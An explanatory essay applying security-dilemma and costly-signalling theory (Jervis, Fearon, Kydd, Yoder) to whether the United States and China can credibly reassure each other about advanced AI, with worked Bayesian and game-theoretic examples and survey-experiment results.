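# Whether states can credibly signal peaceful intent about advanced AI, and what mutual-benefit proposals add

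## Why states find it hard to judge a rival's intentions about AI

Several American companies say they want to build advanced AI, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Chinese developers are also building powerful systems. Advanced AI would have large military and economic effects, so Washington and Beijing each need to work out what the other would do with it. Both describe their aims as peaceful, but neither can observe the other's intentions directly.

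A state can observe a rival's AI capability more easily than its intent. Capability is what a state could do with its chips, models and weapons, while intent is what it would choose to do. A large training cluster draws power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain, all of which a foreign intelligence service can watch. But according to War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake*, the same cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A rival can therefore count the machines fairly well and still know little about their purpose.

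Intent can also change. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) observed that leaders who sincerely accept the existing order "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". New leaders come to power, and new opportunities tempt existing leaders. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage accounts for this in his definition in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, which says outsiders should be confident that a developer has no current plan to harm others and that any change of plan would show early enough for them to respond. A truthful statement about current aims meets only the first requirement.

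### The security dilemma

Two states that want nothing from each other can still end up as enemies. Jervis traced this to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. States seldom have an equivalent of the bars a householder can put on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that strong could also seize German trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

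The dilemma would matter less if states could recognise each other's aims. A security-seeking state prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a rival, while an expansionist state would exploit a rival's restraint if it could. Each state knows its own type but has to guess the other's. Models usually give security-seeking states the preferences of a Stag Hunt and expansionist states those of a Prisoner's Dilemma (Yoder 2026, *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*).

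| Order of preference | Security-seeking state (Stag Hunt) | Expansionist state (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Both show restraint | It arms, the rival shows restraint |
| Next | It arms, the rival shows restraint | Both show restraint |
| Next | Both arm | Both arm |
| Worst | It shows restraint, the rival arms | It shows restraint, the rival arms |

The two columns differ only in the order of their top two entries. Because the bottom halves are the same, a security-seeking state that expects its rival to arm will arm too, just as an expansionist state would.

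A security-seeking state may need a lot of trust in its rival before it chooses restraint. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 4, arming while its rival shows restraint at 3, mutual arming at 2, and showing restraint while its rival arms at 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival shows restraint, the expected value of restraint is 4*p* and that of arming is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice only if *p* exceeds two-thirds. If the worst outcome falls from 0 to −10, as it might for a state that thought its survival was at stake, *p* must exceed twelve-thirteenths, or about 92 percent, even though the state's own aims have not changed. Jervis similarly argued that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else.

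### Where AI falls on Jervis's two variables

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on two things. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. In an arms race, this balance affects how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar of attacking force. In a crisis, it affects whether a state gains by striking first. Beliefs about the balance matter as much as the facts. European governments mobilised in 1914 in the belief that the attacker would win quickly, but trench warfare favoured the defender.

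The other variable is whether defensive weapons and policies look different from offensive ones. If they do, security-seeking states can recognise each other by choosing defensive ones, and they get a warning when another state starts acquiring offensive weapons. Even fortifications are not a perfect sign of defensive intent, since Hitler also built a line of forts. Jervis combined the two variables into four situations.

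| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even security-seeking states behave like aggressors | The dilemma persists in a milder form, and security-seeking states can often find compatible policies |
| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression remains possible; arms purchases give warning | Doubly stable |

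The evidence is fairly clear that offensive and defensive AI postures look alike, and software security is the best example. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write code to exploit many of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software, on the reasoning that the skills that make such a model dangerous also make it valuable for defence. Defenders and attackers must both find a flaw before they can patch or exploit it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further, arguing that defenders should build AI agents that attack the defenders' own systems, to predict what real attackers will do. A foreign observer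 who learns that a government is training such agents therefore learns little about its intentions. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that it expects the same overlap in other fields as models improve.

With a general-purpose technology, a rival also has to distinguish military from civilian use. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, asking how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart and how widely each technology is used across the economy and the armed forces. Arms control failed for almost every technology that was widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to distinguish, including drones and cyber weapons. Verifying limits on such a technology requires intrusive inspections, which would reveal much that is unrelated to the agreement. Brundage sees a similar problem for AI, where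 the information that would prove good intent may also expose secrets.

Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage is much less settled. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used Project Glasswing to measure it. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms, but the number exploited did not change. The study therefore found that attackers gained nothing from the extra disclosures, but it did not show that attacks declined. Nobody outside the programme could use a model as strong, so the results also don't show what happens when both sides have equal models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the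 balance as uncertain and partly dependent on who gets access.

Access in this case followed national lines. Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China and Russia. American software became harder to attack, while a tool able to find flaws in Chinese software stayed with an American company and its partners. Beijing could therefore see a programme that Anthropic set up for defence as a gain in offensive power, which is an ordinary case of the security dilemma.

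Some writers expect advanced AI to end up in the most stable corner of Jervis's table. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that AI could design and build defensive systems on a vast scale, along with the means for each side to verify that the other is keeping its promises. The result would be defensive stability, in which neither side could successfully attack the other. This is a forecast about systems that do not yet exist. For now, AI belongs in the table's top row, where offensive and defensive postures look alike, and it is not yet clear whether offense or defense has the advantage.

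### Why both kinds of state claim to be peaceful

A government's statements, like its equipment, usually reveal little about its intentions, and Yoder explains why. Both security-seeking and expansionist states want to convince rivals that they are not a threat. Security-seeking states want this because they benefit from cooperation, and expansionist states because suspicious rivals would arm against them or hold them back before they were ready. Words alone therefore cannot distinguish the two. A signal is believable only if an expansionist state would lose too much by copying it.

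Reassurance is easy to confuse with coercive bargaining. A state trying to reassure a rival has an incentive to seem more peaceful than it is. In coercive bargaining, two states already know they want the same thing, such as a piece of territory, and each tries to win concessions by seeming more determined than it is. Yoder notes that two states can do both at once. The United States bargains with China over Taiwan while remaining unsure whether China means to uphold or challenge the wider international order. A harsh statement may therefore be a negotiating position on one issue and reveal little about the speaker's broader aims.

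Reassurance arises, in Yoder's account, only under three conditions:

- The receiver is uncertain about the sender's aims. If it already knew them, for good or ill, there would be nothing to signal.
- The real conflict of aims is limited. The greediest states would rather press their demands at once than wait, so they do not bother to pose as friends.
- The receiver can protect itself at the sender's expense. Otherwise the sender has nothing to fear from being distrusted.

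All three conditions plausibly hold between the United States and China today. The last is the easiest to see. In October 2022 Washington restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) connects these restrictions to American doubts about whether Chinese technology would stay in civilian hands. American distrust thus harmed China. The last condition also implies that a state too far ahead for others to hurt would have little reason to reassure them.

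### Decisive strategic advantage and preventive attack

The worry about AI is that it might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI could do this. The weapons and cyberattacks that people imagine are speculative, and the leading state would have to limit the harm from its rivals' retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could bear. That would require a demanding set of technical conditions to hold at once.

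Fear of such an advantage can do damage even if the advantage is impossible. A government that expects a rival to gain the power to destroy it may prefer a preventive attack, meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger. Patell and Guest formalise the choice. Let *c* be the harm from fighting now, *V* the harm if the leader later exploits its advantage, and *p* the probability that it will. Waiting is rational only if *p* is at most *c*/*V*. If exploitation would be ten times as bad as war, attacking becomes rational once the government believes the probability of exploitation is above 10 percent.

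That calculation assumes the advantage will arrive and that an attack would prevent it. If the worried government instead sees only a one-in-four chance of the advantage ever arriving, it can tolerate four times as much suspicion, up to 40 percent. Patell and Guest therefore think reassurance is more feasible in practice than in the worst case, since it only has to keep the rival's suspicion below the level at which it would attack, not prove good intent.

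Analysts disagree widely about how likely preventive attacks are and what an attack would reveal about the attacker's intentions. An article in AI Frontiers defends the threat to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI as self-defence, while Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND call such threats "unilateral and coercive". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a frightened state seeking security and an expansionist state protecting its lead might carry out the same sabotage.

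### When companies stand in for states

In the United States, private companies build the most capable AI, so it is unclear whose intentions a foreign government should judge. Patell and Guest give several reasons why rivals may treat a company's capability as the state's own. The government can buy what the companies make, and the Pentagon has already signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government might also form closer ties with the companies, and even if it doesn't, rivals may believe that it has.

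There is evidence that states can read a company's AI achievement as a signal of its country's power. In 2016 Google DeepMind released AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go. Xiao (2025), in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, analysed more than 11,000 Chinese military publications, using a statistical method that estimates what would have happened without the release. Xiao found that the release led to a significant increase in Chinese military writing on AI, and that the Chinese military took the company's achievement as a signal of American power.

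Americans view Chinese companies in much the same way. Kot argues that outsiders judge a country's technology partly by how far private firms answer to the state and how closely civilian and military industry are linked. From the 1990s Washington approved exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly strengthen its military. As civilian and military uses became harder to separate, it moved towards restrictions on the whole country. Kot acknowledges that this is a single case and may not generalise. But American views of Chinese companies have hardened. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of Chinese AI, describes a Communist Party that "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". Procurement records give this some support. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, private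 companies won most of the contracts to build military tools on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. However, American AI companies also sell to their country's military, and such sales do not make a company an arm of the state.

Companies can also undercut their government's reassurances without meaning to. The announcement of Project Glasswing, a defensive programme, reported discussions with American officials and argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A Chinese analyst has reason to take that statement seriously even if nobody in Washington approved it.

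### The argument to be tested

Drexler suggests that one state propose a joint security framework and press its rival to accept it, backed by open technical analysis that both sides can check. Because the framework "manifestly reduces risks for both parties", Drexler argues, it makes the proposer's intentions more credible. If the rival understands that the framework is feasible and still rejects it, the refusal signals potential hostile intent.

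A rival can infer a state's intentions from whether it offers or refuses mutual security only if expansionist and security-seeking states behave differently. The rival learns little from an offer if an expansionist state would make the same one to buy time or look reasonable, and little from a refusal if a security-seeking state might also refuse because it fears cheating or exposure. A framework could still be worth having in that case if it changed a state's incentives so that its aims mattered less. The question is whether proposing mutual security informs a rival about a state's aims, changes the state's incentives, or does neither.

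## What makes a signal of peaceful intent believable

Yoder points out that the believability of a signal of peaceful intent depends on what a dishonest sender would lose by sending it, not on how much the sender gives up. A promise that requires no sacrifice from an honest state is believable if it would be ruinous for a state that was pretending. Even a large sacrifice reveals little if a pretender would gladly make it too.

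### How far a signal should change a rival's beliefs

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, makes this precise. It is easiest to use with odds. If a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be security-seeking or expansionist, the odds are 1 to 1. After a signal:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a security-seeking state would send the signal ÷ chance that an expansionist state would send it)

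Suppose the rival closes a military AI programme and lets foreign inspectors confirm it. The government estimates that 60 percent of security-seeking states in the rival's position would do this, but only 10 percent of expansionist ones. The ratio is 6, so the odds rise from even to 6 to 1, and the government becomes about 86 percent confident that its rival is security-seeking. A declaration of peaceful aims would not change the odds if 95 percent of both kinds of state would make one, because the ratio would be 1.

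With the same numbers, the odds depend heavily on how much a pretender would lose by closing its programme. If every security-seeking state closed its programme, the odds would rise only to 10 to 1. But if closure were so painful for expansionist states that only 1 percent accepted it, the odds would reach 60 to 1.

The result also depends on the receiver's initial confidence that its rival is peaceful. A government that began with odds of 1 to 9, or 10 percent confidence, would move to 6 to 9, or 40 percent, and would still think its rival was probably expansionist. Two governments can therefore watch the same act, reason correctly and disagree about what it means. In practice no government can measure these percentages, because it has too few comparable cases. The formula is mainly useful as a reminder to ask how often a pretender would do the same thing.

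### Cheap talk, signals and indices

Cheap talk is a statement that a government can make and later go back on without losing anything. Patell and Guest give private diplomatic assurances as the standard example but don't dismiss them. If American officials stress the same aims year after year, a foreign government may lean slightly towards the friendlier interpretation, and regular meetings give it a chance to notice if those aims change.

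A state's statement is more believable when the listener's reaction to it hurts the state that made it. Yoder describes a model by the political scientist Robert Trager in which two states bargain over two issues. A state that admits it cares more about one of them gives up its chance of concessions on the other, so the admission is believable. In the 1960s, for example, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more credible.

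Reassurance reverses this incentive. A state with hostile aims wants to attribute its aggression to a goal its rival hardly cares about. Nazi Germany did this in the 1930s, when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. Yoder sees a similar ambiguity in China's claims in the South China Sea. The claims might reflect national identity, which matters little to Washington, or a wish to control trade routes, which matters a great deal. Beijing has reason to cite national identity either way.

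Jervis (1970) also distinguished signals from what he called indices. Signals, in his sense, mean what sender and receiver agree they mean, so a deceiver can send them as easily as anyone else. Indices are evidence that observers believe is tied to a state's real aims or abilities and is therefore hard to fake. Later writers use "signal" more broadly, to include costly acts. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) describes this report as one of the key pieces of intelligence that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received just before he proposed a settlement. An order to hospitals looks more like real preparation for war than a speech does.

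An index stops working once the state being observed learns to manipulate it. A government that knows which data centres its rival watches can move sensitive work to others. Indices of peaceful intent are also harder to find than indices of hostility, because an observer can spot preparations for an attack, but seeing none may only mean that the state has hidden them.

### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon identified two ways to make a signal costly, and Quek added two more. The four differ in whether the state bears the cost now or later and in whether the cost depends on what the state does next. *Decoding Intentions*, published in 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the scheme to AI.

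| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does it depend on what the state does next? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the state can offset the cost by keeping its word | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

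Real signals usually mix these costs. Mobilising troops is the standard example of a sunk cost, but it also improves a state's chance of winning, which changes what it will want to do later. American nuclear weapons in Europe combine sunk and installment costs. According to Quek, building storage for them at existing airbases cost $384 million in total, and maintaining one such base costs about $260 million a year.

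A state can promise to keep incurring installment costs and then stop. Quek notes that such a signal may need some form of tying hands to support it. For AI, though, if a state stopped funding or admitting inspections, its rival would have some warning that the state's plans might have changed.

The usual examples of reducible costs concern threats. A state that builds bomb shelters pays for them now but loses fewer people if war comes, which makes its threat to fight more believable. An assurance instead needs a cost that the state recovers by keeping the peace. Patell and Guest suggest that a state might place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise. They regard this as promising in theory but largely unprecedented.

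Small costs may have no effect on credibility. In December 2017 Quek asked 1,707 American adults to judge a fictional country that was threatening war over a piece of territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. For sunk costs, installment costs and tying hands, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 clearly was. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both levels. In an earlier experiment by Quek, players with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so paying was informative, but their opponents gave way just as often when nobody had paid one. Both experiments were about threats, so they are only indirect evidence about assurances.

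### What the four costs mean for AI

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that cause the sender to lose something if it backs down. That describes tying hands well, but a state incurs a sunk cost whether it backs down or not. Some of CSET's examples are also weak because a state pretending to be peaceful would have its own reasons to do them. An expansionist state would want testing facilities and interpretable models too, since its armed forces need systems that behave as expected, so building them is little evidence of a state's aims, even though it is expensive. Accounting tools for the chips in data centres, another of CSET's examples, are more promising because they would hinder a state that meant to train a secret military model.

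CSET worked through three cases:

- **Military AI and autonomy**, where governments signal how they intend to use AI in their armed forces.
- **"Democratic AI"**, the American effort to build human rights, civil liberties and privacy into AI systems.
- **Company decisions about releasing large language models.** One example was Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude model until a competitor had released something similar, which the study treated as an installment cost.

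The last case shows why company signals are hard for a foreign government to use. Holding back a product may be good evidence that a company does not want to encourage a rush, but it is much weaker evidence about what Washington would do with the same technology.

CSET also warns that signals can contradict one another. American support for democratic AI shows a commitment to certain values, but it could alienate partners who don't share them and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing is a more recent mixed message.

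Suppose a peaceful state is six times as likely as an expansionist one to send a particular signal. If a state sends it and then does something that an expansionist state is three times as likely to do, the combined ratio under Bayes' rule is only 2, assuming the two acts are independent evidence. CSET recommends that governments include costly signals in table-top exercises with both allies and competitors to learn how others would interpret them. That seems sensible, because the sender's view of a signal is a poor guide to how a suspicious rival will see it.

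### Informing a rival and binding oneself

A costly act can reassure a rival by informing it about the sender's aims, or by binding the sender so that its aims matter less. Patell and Guest make the same distinction, between conveying information and shaping the choices a state will face later.

In their pure form, sunk and installment costs can only provide information about a state's intent. They don't make aggression less attractive, because the state bears them whatever it does next. Let *C* be the cost of the signal, *S* what a security-seeking state gains when its rival trusts it, and *E* what an expansionist state gains from the same trust. The signal distinguishes the two states only if *C* is more than *E* and less than *S*. If *E* is larger than *S*, any cost high enough to deter the expansionist state will also deter the security-seeking one. Patell and Guest think a state on course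 for a decisive strategic advantage would be in this position, because an expansionist state would gain the most from being left alone until it was ready.

Tying hands, or making a promise that carries a penalty if broken, can restrain a state as well as reveal its type. Suppose an expansionist state would gain 10 by breaking a promise of restraint. If the penalty is 4, the state will make the promise, later break it and come out 6 ahead. Peaceful and expansionist states then both make the promise, so it doesn't reveal which type a state is (pooling). If the penalty is 12, breaking the promise would leave the expansionist state 2 worse off. It might then refuse to make the promise, in which case making it would identify a state as peaceful (separation). Or it might make the promise and keep it. The rival would not learn which type it faced, but it would be safe for as long as the penalty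 held.

The extreme case is a foreclosure guarantee, Patell and Guest's term for an act that makes a later attack very difficult or impossible. A rival sure of such a guarantee would not need to know anything about the other state's aims.

A rival can learn from a signal only if it can judge what a state that was only pretending to be peaceful would have done, while relying on a binding promise requires judging whether the penalty for breaking it is real and will last. Binding has one clear advantage, since a new government may not share the aims its predecessor revealed but can inherit the penalty for breaking its predecessor's promise. This helps only if the new government still fears the penalty.

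### Why assurances are harder to make costly than threats

Governments can make their threats believable by making them in public. A leader who promises to fight and then backs down looks weak or incompetent, and voters may punish the leader for it. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. A leader who intends to fight will not face the penalty, and so can make the strongest possible public commitment without risking it. The same commitment is a serious risk for a leader who is bluffing. Fearon concluded that a half-hearted threat is a sign of weakness, because a determined state would have gone further.

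Yoder argues that this mechanism often fails for assurances because publics tend to value a reputation for toughness and are more willing to punish concessions than displays of strength. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has suggested that leaders could bind themselves by publicly adopting a pacifist ideology. Yoder replies that this would also stop them from acting against hostile third countries.

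Allies might punish the state instead, but only if it depended on them, they had a credible option to leave, and they disapproved of what it had done. An ally that feared the same rival might approve.

An assurance about AI is also harder to make credible because it would have to outlast several leaders, whereas a threat in a crisis comes from one leader and lasts for days or weeks. Fearon thought that leaders would struggle to tie their successors' hands, which leaves sunk costs as the way to signal peaceful intent.

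Restraint also tends to weaken an honest state, because cutting its forces or passing up an easy gain leaves it worse off against third countries as well as its rival. Choosing only defensive weapons is convincing when offence is more efficient, but the state then gets less security for its money. If defence is more efficient, the state gives up little, but many expansionist states would make the same choice. Observers must also be able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and with AI they mostly can't. By contrast, a state that deploys troops to show resolve is better prepared if war comes.

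When a signal leaves security-seeking states exposed, fewer of them send it, and it becomes weaker evidence of peaceful intent. Suppose only 5 percent of expansionist states would accept a deep cut in military AI. If 90 percent of security-seeking states would accept it, they are 18 times as likely to accept as expansionist states. If the cut leaves them so exposed that only 20 percent accept it, they are only 4 times as likely. Most security-seeking states would then be sending no signal, and their rivals would have little evidence of their intent.

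Support for international institutions has the same flaw as a signal. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not tell whether the protectionist United States opposed a liberal trading order or was letting Britain pay for it. Yoder concludes that reassurance is harder than signalling resolve, though still possible. Kydd is more optimistic. He argues, from his model of building trust gradually, that states can always find a gesture that distinguishes peaceful states from hostile ones.

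### Do people punish leaders who break assurances?

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) is the best-documented study in favour. In the summer of 2014, the researchers gave 2,226 Americans a scenario in which one foreign country invaded another. In some versions the US president threatened to send troops to push out the invader, and in others the president said the United States would stay out. The president then either stuck to that position or reversed it. The table shows the share of respondents who approved.

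| What the president did | Had said so beforehand | Had said the opposite | Had said the opposite, but cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed out | 51% | 29% | 65% |
| Used force | 53% | 41% | 51% |

The president lost 22 points of approval for breaking a threat and 12 for breaking a promise to stay out. When the president cited new information, the penalty for breaking the promise shrank to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This matters for AI because a government that wanted to abandon a pledge could easily say that new intelligence about its rival had left it no choice.

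Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents may have understood "stay out" as "stay out for now". The promise also concerned a war between two other countries, and breaking it meant helping the victim of an invasion. The experiment does not show how Americans would react if a president broke an assurance to a rival, which is a different kind of promise.

The 12-point penalty may not be stable either. Takei and Paolino (2022), in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. They again found that people punished a president who backed down from a threat. But a president who used force after promising to stay out was no less popular than one who had been consistent. They suggest that the earlier result may depend on the period or the context.

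On the other side, Kai Quek's *Type II Audience Costs* (2017) used a design similar to Levy's and found that people did punish a leader for breaking a commitment to peace, according to Takei's *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2025). The replication repeated only Levy's experiment, so Yoder overstates the case in writing that both positive results have failed to replicate. Yoder's stronger objection is that these experiments imitate a short crisis, while reassurance between great powers means convincing a rival about general aims over many years.

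Most of this work uses American respondents, but public opinion can matter in one-party states too. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) reports survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, in which the Chinese government also faced disapproval for empty threats and commitments. This makes it more plausible that Beijing can make a commitment more believable by making it publicly. It doesn't show that Chinese citizens would object if their government broke a promise of restraint towards the United States.

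A broken assurance may do more damage abroad than at home. In May 2024 Takei asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half also learned that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

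For China, news of the broken commitment lowered the average rating by 0.40 points and the share who thought they would likely believe China in future by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average fell by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Americans judged a rival's broken promise more harshly than an ally's. The buildup was the same in both conditions, so the experiment isolates the effect of the broken promise fairly well.

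An earlier experiment by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro also found that a record of broken commitments made China's assurances less believable, by about 0.30 points on a five-point scale. But in the scenario where China had broken its commitments, it had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression.

Takei's results were much weaker for respondents' support for the country's new policy, their willingness to work with its government, and their trust in its government and its citizens. Only three of the eight results showed a significant penalty, and China's penalty was no larger than Japan's on any of these measures. People who no longer believed China's promises were often still willing to cooperate with it on shared problems.

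It is also unclear whether the prospect of losing credibility makes a promise more believable when a state first makes it, as tying hands requires. The loss that Takei measured would matter to a government that expected to need other countries' trust again, but it would do little to restrain one that thought it could win the contest with a single breach.

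## Building trust in small steps, in theory and in the laboratory

Kydd's claim that peaceful states can always find a gesture that hostile ones would not copy comes from a model in which two states interact twice. The first round tests trust on a minor issue, and if it goes well, the states can cooperate on something larger. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that this works when trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

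### Kydd's two-round game

In each round, both states decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. For AI, the first round might be an exchange of information about accidents and the second a limit on military systems. After the first round, each state sees what the other did and revises its beliefs. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, print these payoffs for the game:

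| What happens | Security-seeking state gets | Expansionist state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, the rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the rival defects | −1 | −1 |

Trust, written *t*, is the probability each state assigns to the other being security-seeking. For simplicity, both start with the same trust. The first-round stakes, written α, multiply every first-round payoff, so an α of 0.5 means the first round matters half as much as the second.

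If the states met only once, an expansionist state would always defect, and a security-seeking state would cooperate only if *t* were at least one half.

With two rounds, the states may be able to use the first to identify each other. Suppose security-seeking states cooperate in the first round and expansionist states defect, and in the second round a security-seeking state cooperates only with a rival that cooperated in the first. This arrangement is stable if neither kind of state would gain by acting like the other.

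An expansionist state could bluff by cooperating in the first round. Whatever its rival does, this lowers its payoff by α, because defecting would have given it 1 more unit, multiplied by α. A security-seeking rival would then trust it in the second round, and the expansionist state could exploit that trust for a payoff of 2. The chance of meeting such a rival is *t*, so the bluff is worth 2*t* on average. Bluffing therefore brings no net gain if α is at least 2*t*.

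A security-seeking state gains α by cooperating if its rival cooperates too, and loses α if its rival defects. When *t* is below one half, its expected loss from cooperating is α(1 − 2*t*). It can expect to gain 2*t* from mutual cooperation in the second round, so cooperating is worthwhile if α(1 − 2*t*) is no more than 2*t*.

Putting the two conditions together gives the range of stakes at which only security-seeking states cooperate first:

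2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*)

Both kinds of state make a sacrifice to gain a second-round benefit worth 2*t*, but the expansionist state gives up more because it also loses the chance to exploit its rival straight away. The upper limit is therefore above the lower one whenever there is any trust at all. Kydd concluded that security-seeking states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

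| Trust (*t*) | Lowest stakes that deter a bluff | Highest stakes a security-seeking state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

These limits match the predictions Yoder and Haynes calculated for the six levels of stakes in their experiment. When trust is one-third, they predict that the first round will separate the two types at stakes of 0.8 and 1, but not at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Stakes of 2 are at the upper limit, where a security-seeking state is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and they classify that case as mutual defection. Once trust reaches one half, the upper limit disappears because cooperating no longer carries an expected loss. The lower limit remains, at 1 when trust is one half and 1.33 when trust is two-thirds.

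Below the range, expansionist states at least sometimes imitate security-seeking ones, so cooperation is weak evidence of peaceful intent. Above it, both types defect and learn nothing.

A suitable first step always exists in this model, but under deep distrust it is very hard to find. Suppose two governments have 10 percent trust in each other, but the diplomats designing the first step think the figure is 15 percent. They would choose stakes (α) between 0.30 and 0.43, all of which are too high. Because α is measured against the value of the later agreement, diplomats working on advanced AI would also have to estimate that value, and nobody knows how much a limit on systems that do not yet exist would be worth.

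Even well-chosen stakes do not guarantee success. If a state is certain that its rival will defect in both rounds, whatever the rival's type, it has no reason to cooperate alone, so mutual defection is always possible. Kydd sets this outcome aside, arguing that states with enough trust to do better would not settle for it.

### Too cheap to convince or too dangerous to send

Offensive realists, who hold that great powers must compete because no higher authority protects them, doubt that the right first step exists in practice. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, said in the interview *Conversations in International Relations* that security competition depends on the assumption that states can never be certain of each other's intentions. Rosato (2014) argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour is a reliable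 guide to its intentions. His later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, extends the argument to relationships that historians often describe as trusting, such as that between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906.

One objection to signalling, sometimes called the Goldilocks problem, is that signals of peaceful intent will be either absent or unconvincing. When states are vulnerable, a gesture large enough to be convincing is too dangerous even for a peaceful state to make. When states are secure enough to make the gesture safely, a hostile state can make it safely too. Yoder and Haynes trace the objection to Rosato and to Evan Montgomery.

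Kydd's game contains both of these failures, one above the workable range and one below it, but Kydd replies that there is always some space between them. The political scientist Charles Glaser and other optimists add that refusing to cooperate is risky too, since it can start a spiral of hostility with a rival that would have cooperated. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser writes that the standard response to a greedy state is deterrence, but that an insecure state is a harder problem because of the security dilemma. A government that always assumes the worst will treat an insecure state like a greedy one, and may frighten it into arming.

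Mearsheimer is right that governments can't be certain, but they don't need to be, since with the payoffs above, 50 percent trust is enough for cooperation even in a single round. The pessimists have a stronger case when being exploited would be disastrous. If the loss from cooperating with a rival that defects were 10 instead of 1 for both kinds of state, the workable range at 50 percent trust would run only from about 0.18 to 0.22, about as narrow as the original range at 10 percent trust. Governments that think advanced AI could threaten their survival would therefore find it hard to choose a first step even if their relations were fairly good.

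### When states doubt the technology

Cooperation can also fail between states that are sure of each other's good aims. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two states that are uncertain whether military technology favours offence or defence. Each would exploit a cooperative rival if it favours offence, but would rather cooperate with such a rival if it favours defence. Each state has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the balance and cannot see the other's.

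In a hypothetical example, each state estimates the balance between offence and defence on a scale where negative numbers favour offence and positive numbers favour defence, and its estimate can be wrong by up to 1 point. A state with an estimate below −1 is certain that offence has the advantage, so it defects. A state with an estimate just above −1 thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is lower than its own and that the rival will therefore defect. If being exploited would hurt it more than breaking off cooperation, those odds are too risky, so it defects too. A state with a slightly higher estimate reasons the same way about the states below it, and so on up the scale. Even a state with an estimate of 10, which knows that defence has the advantage and that its rival knows this too, ends up defecting.

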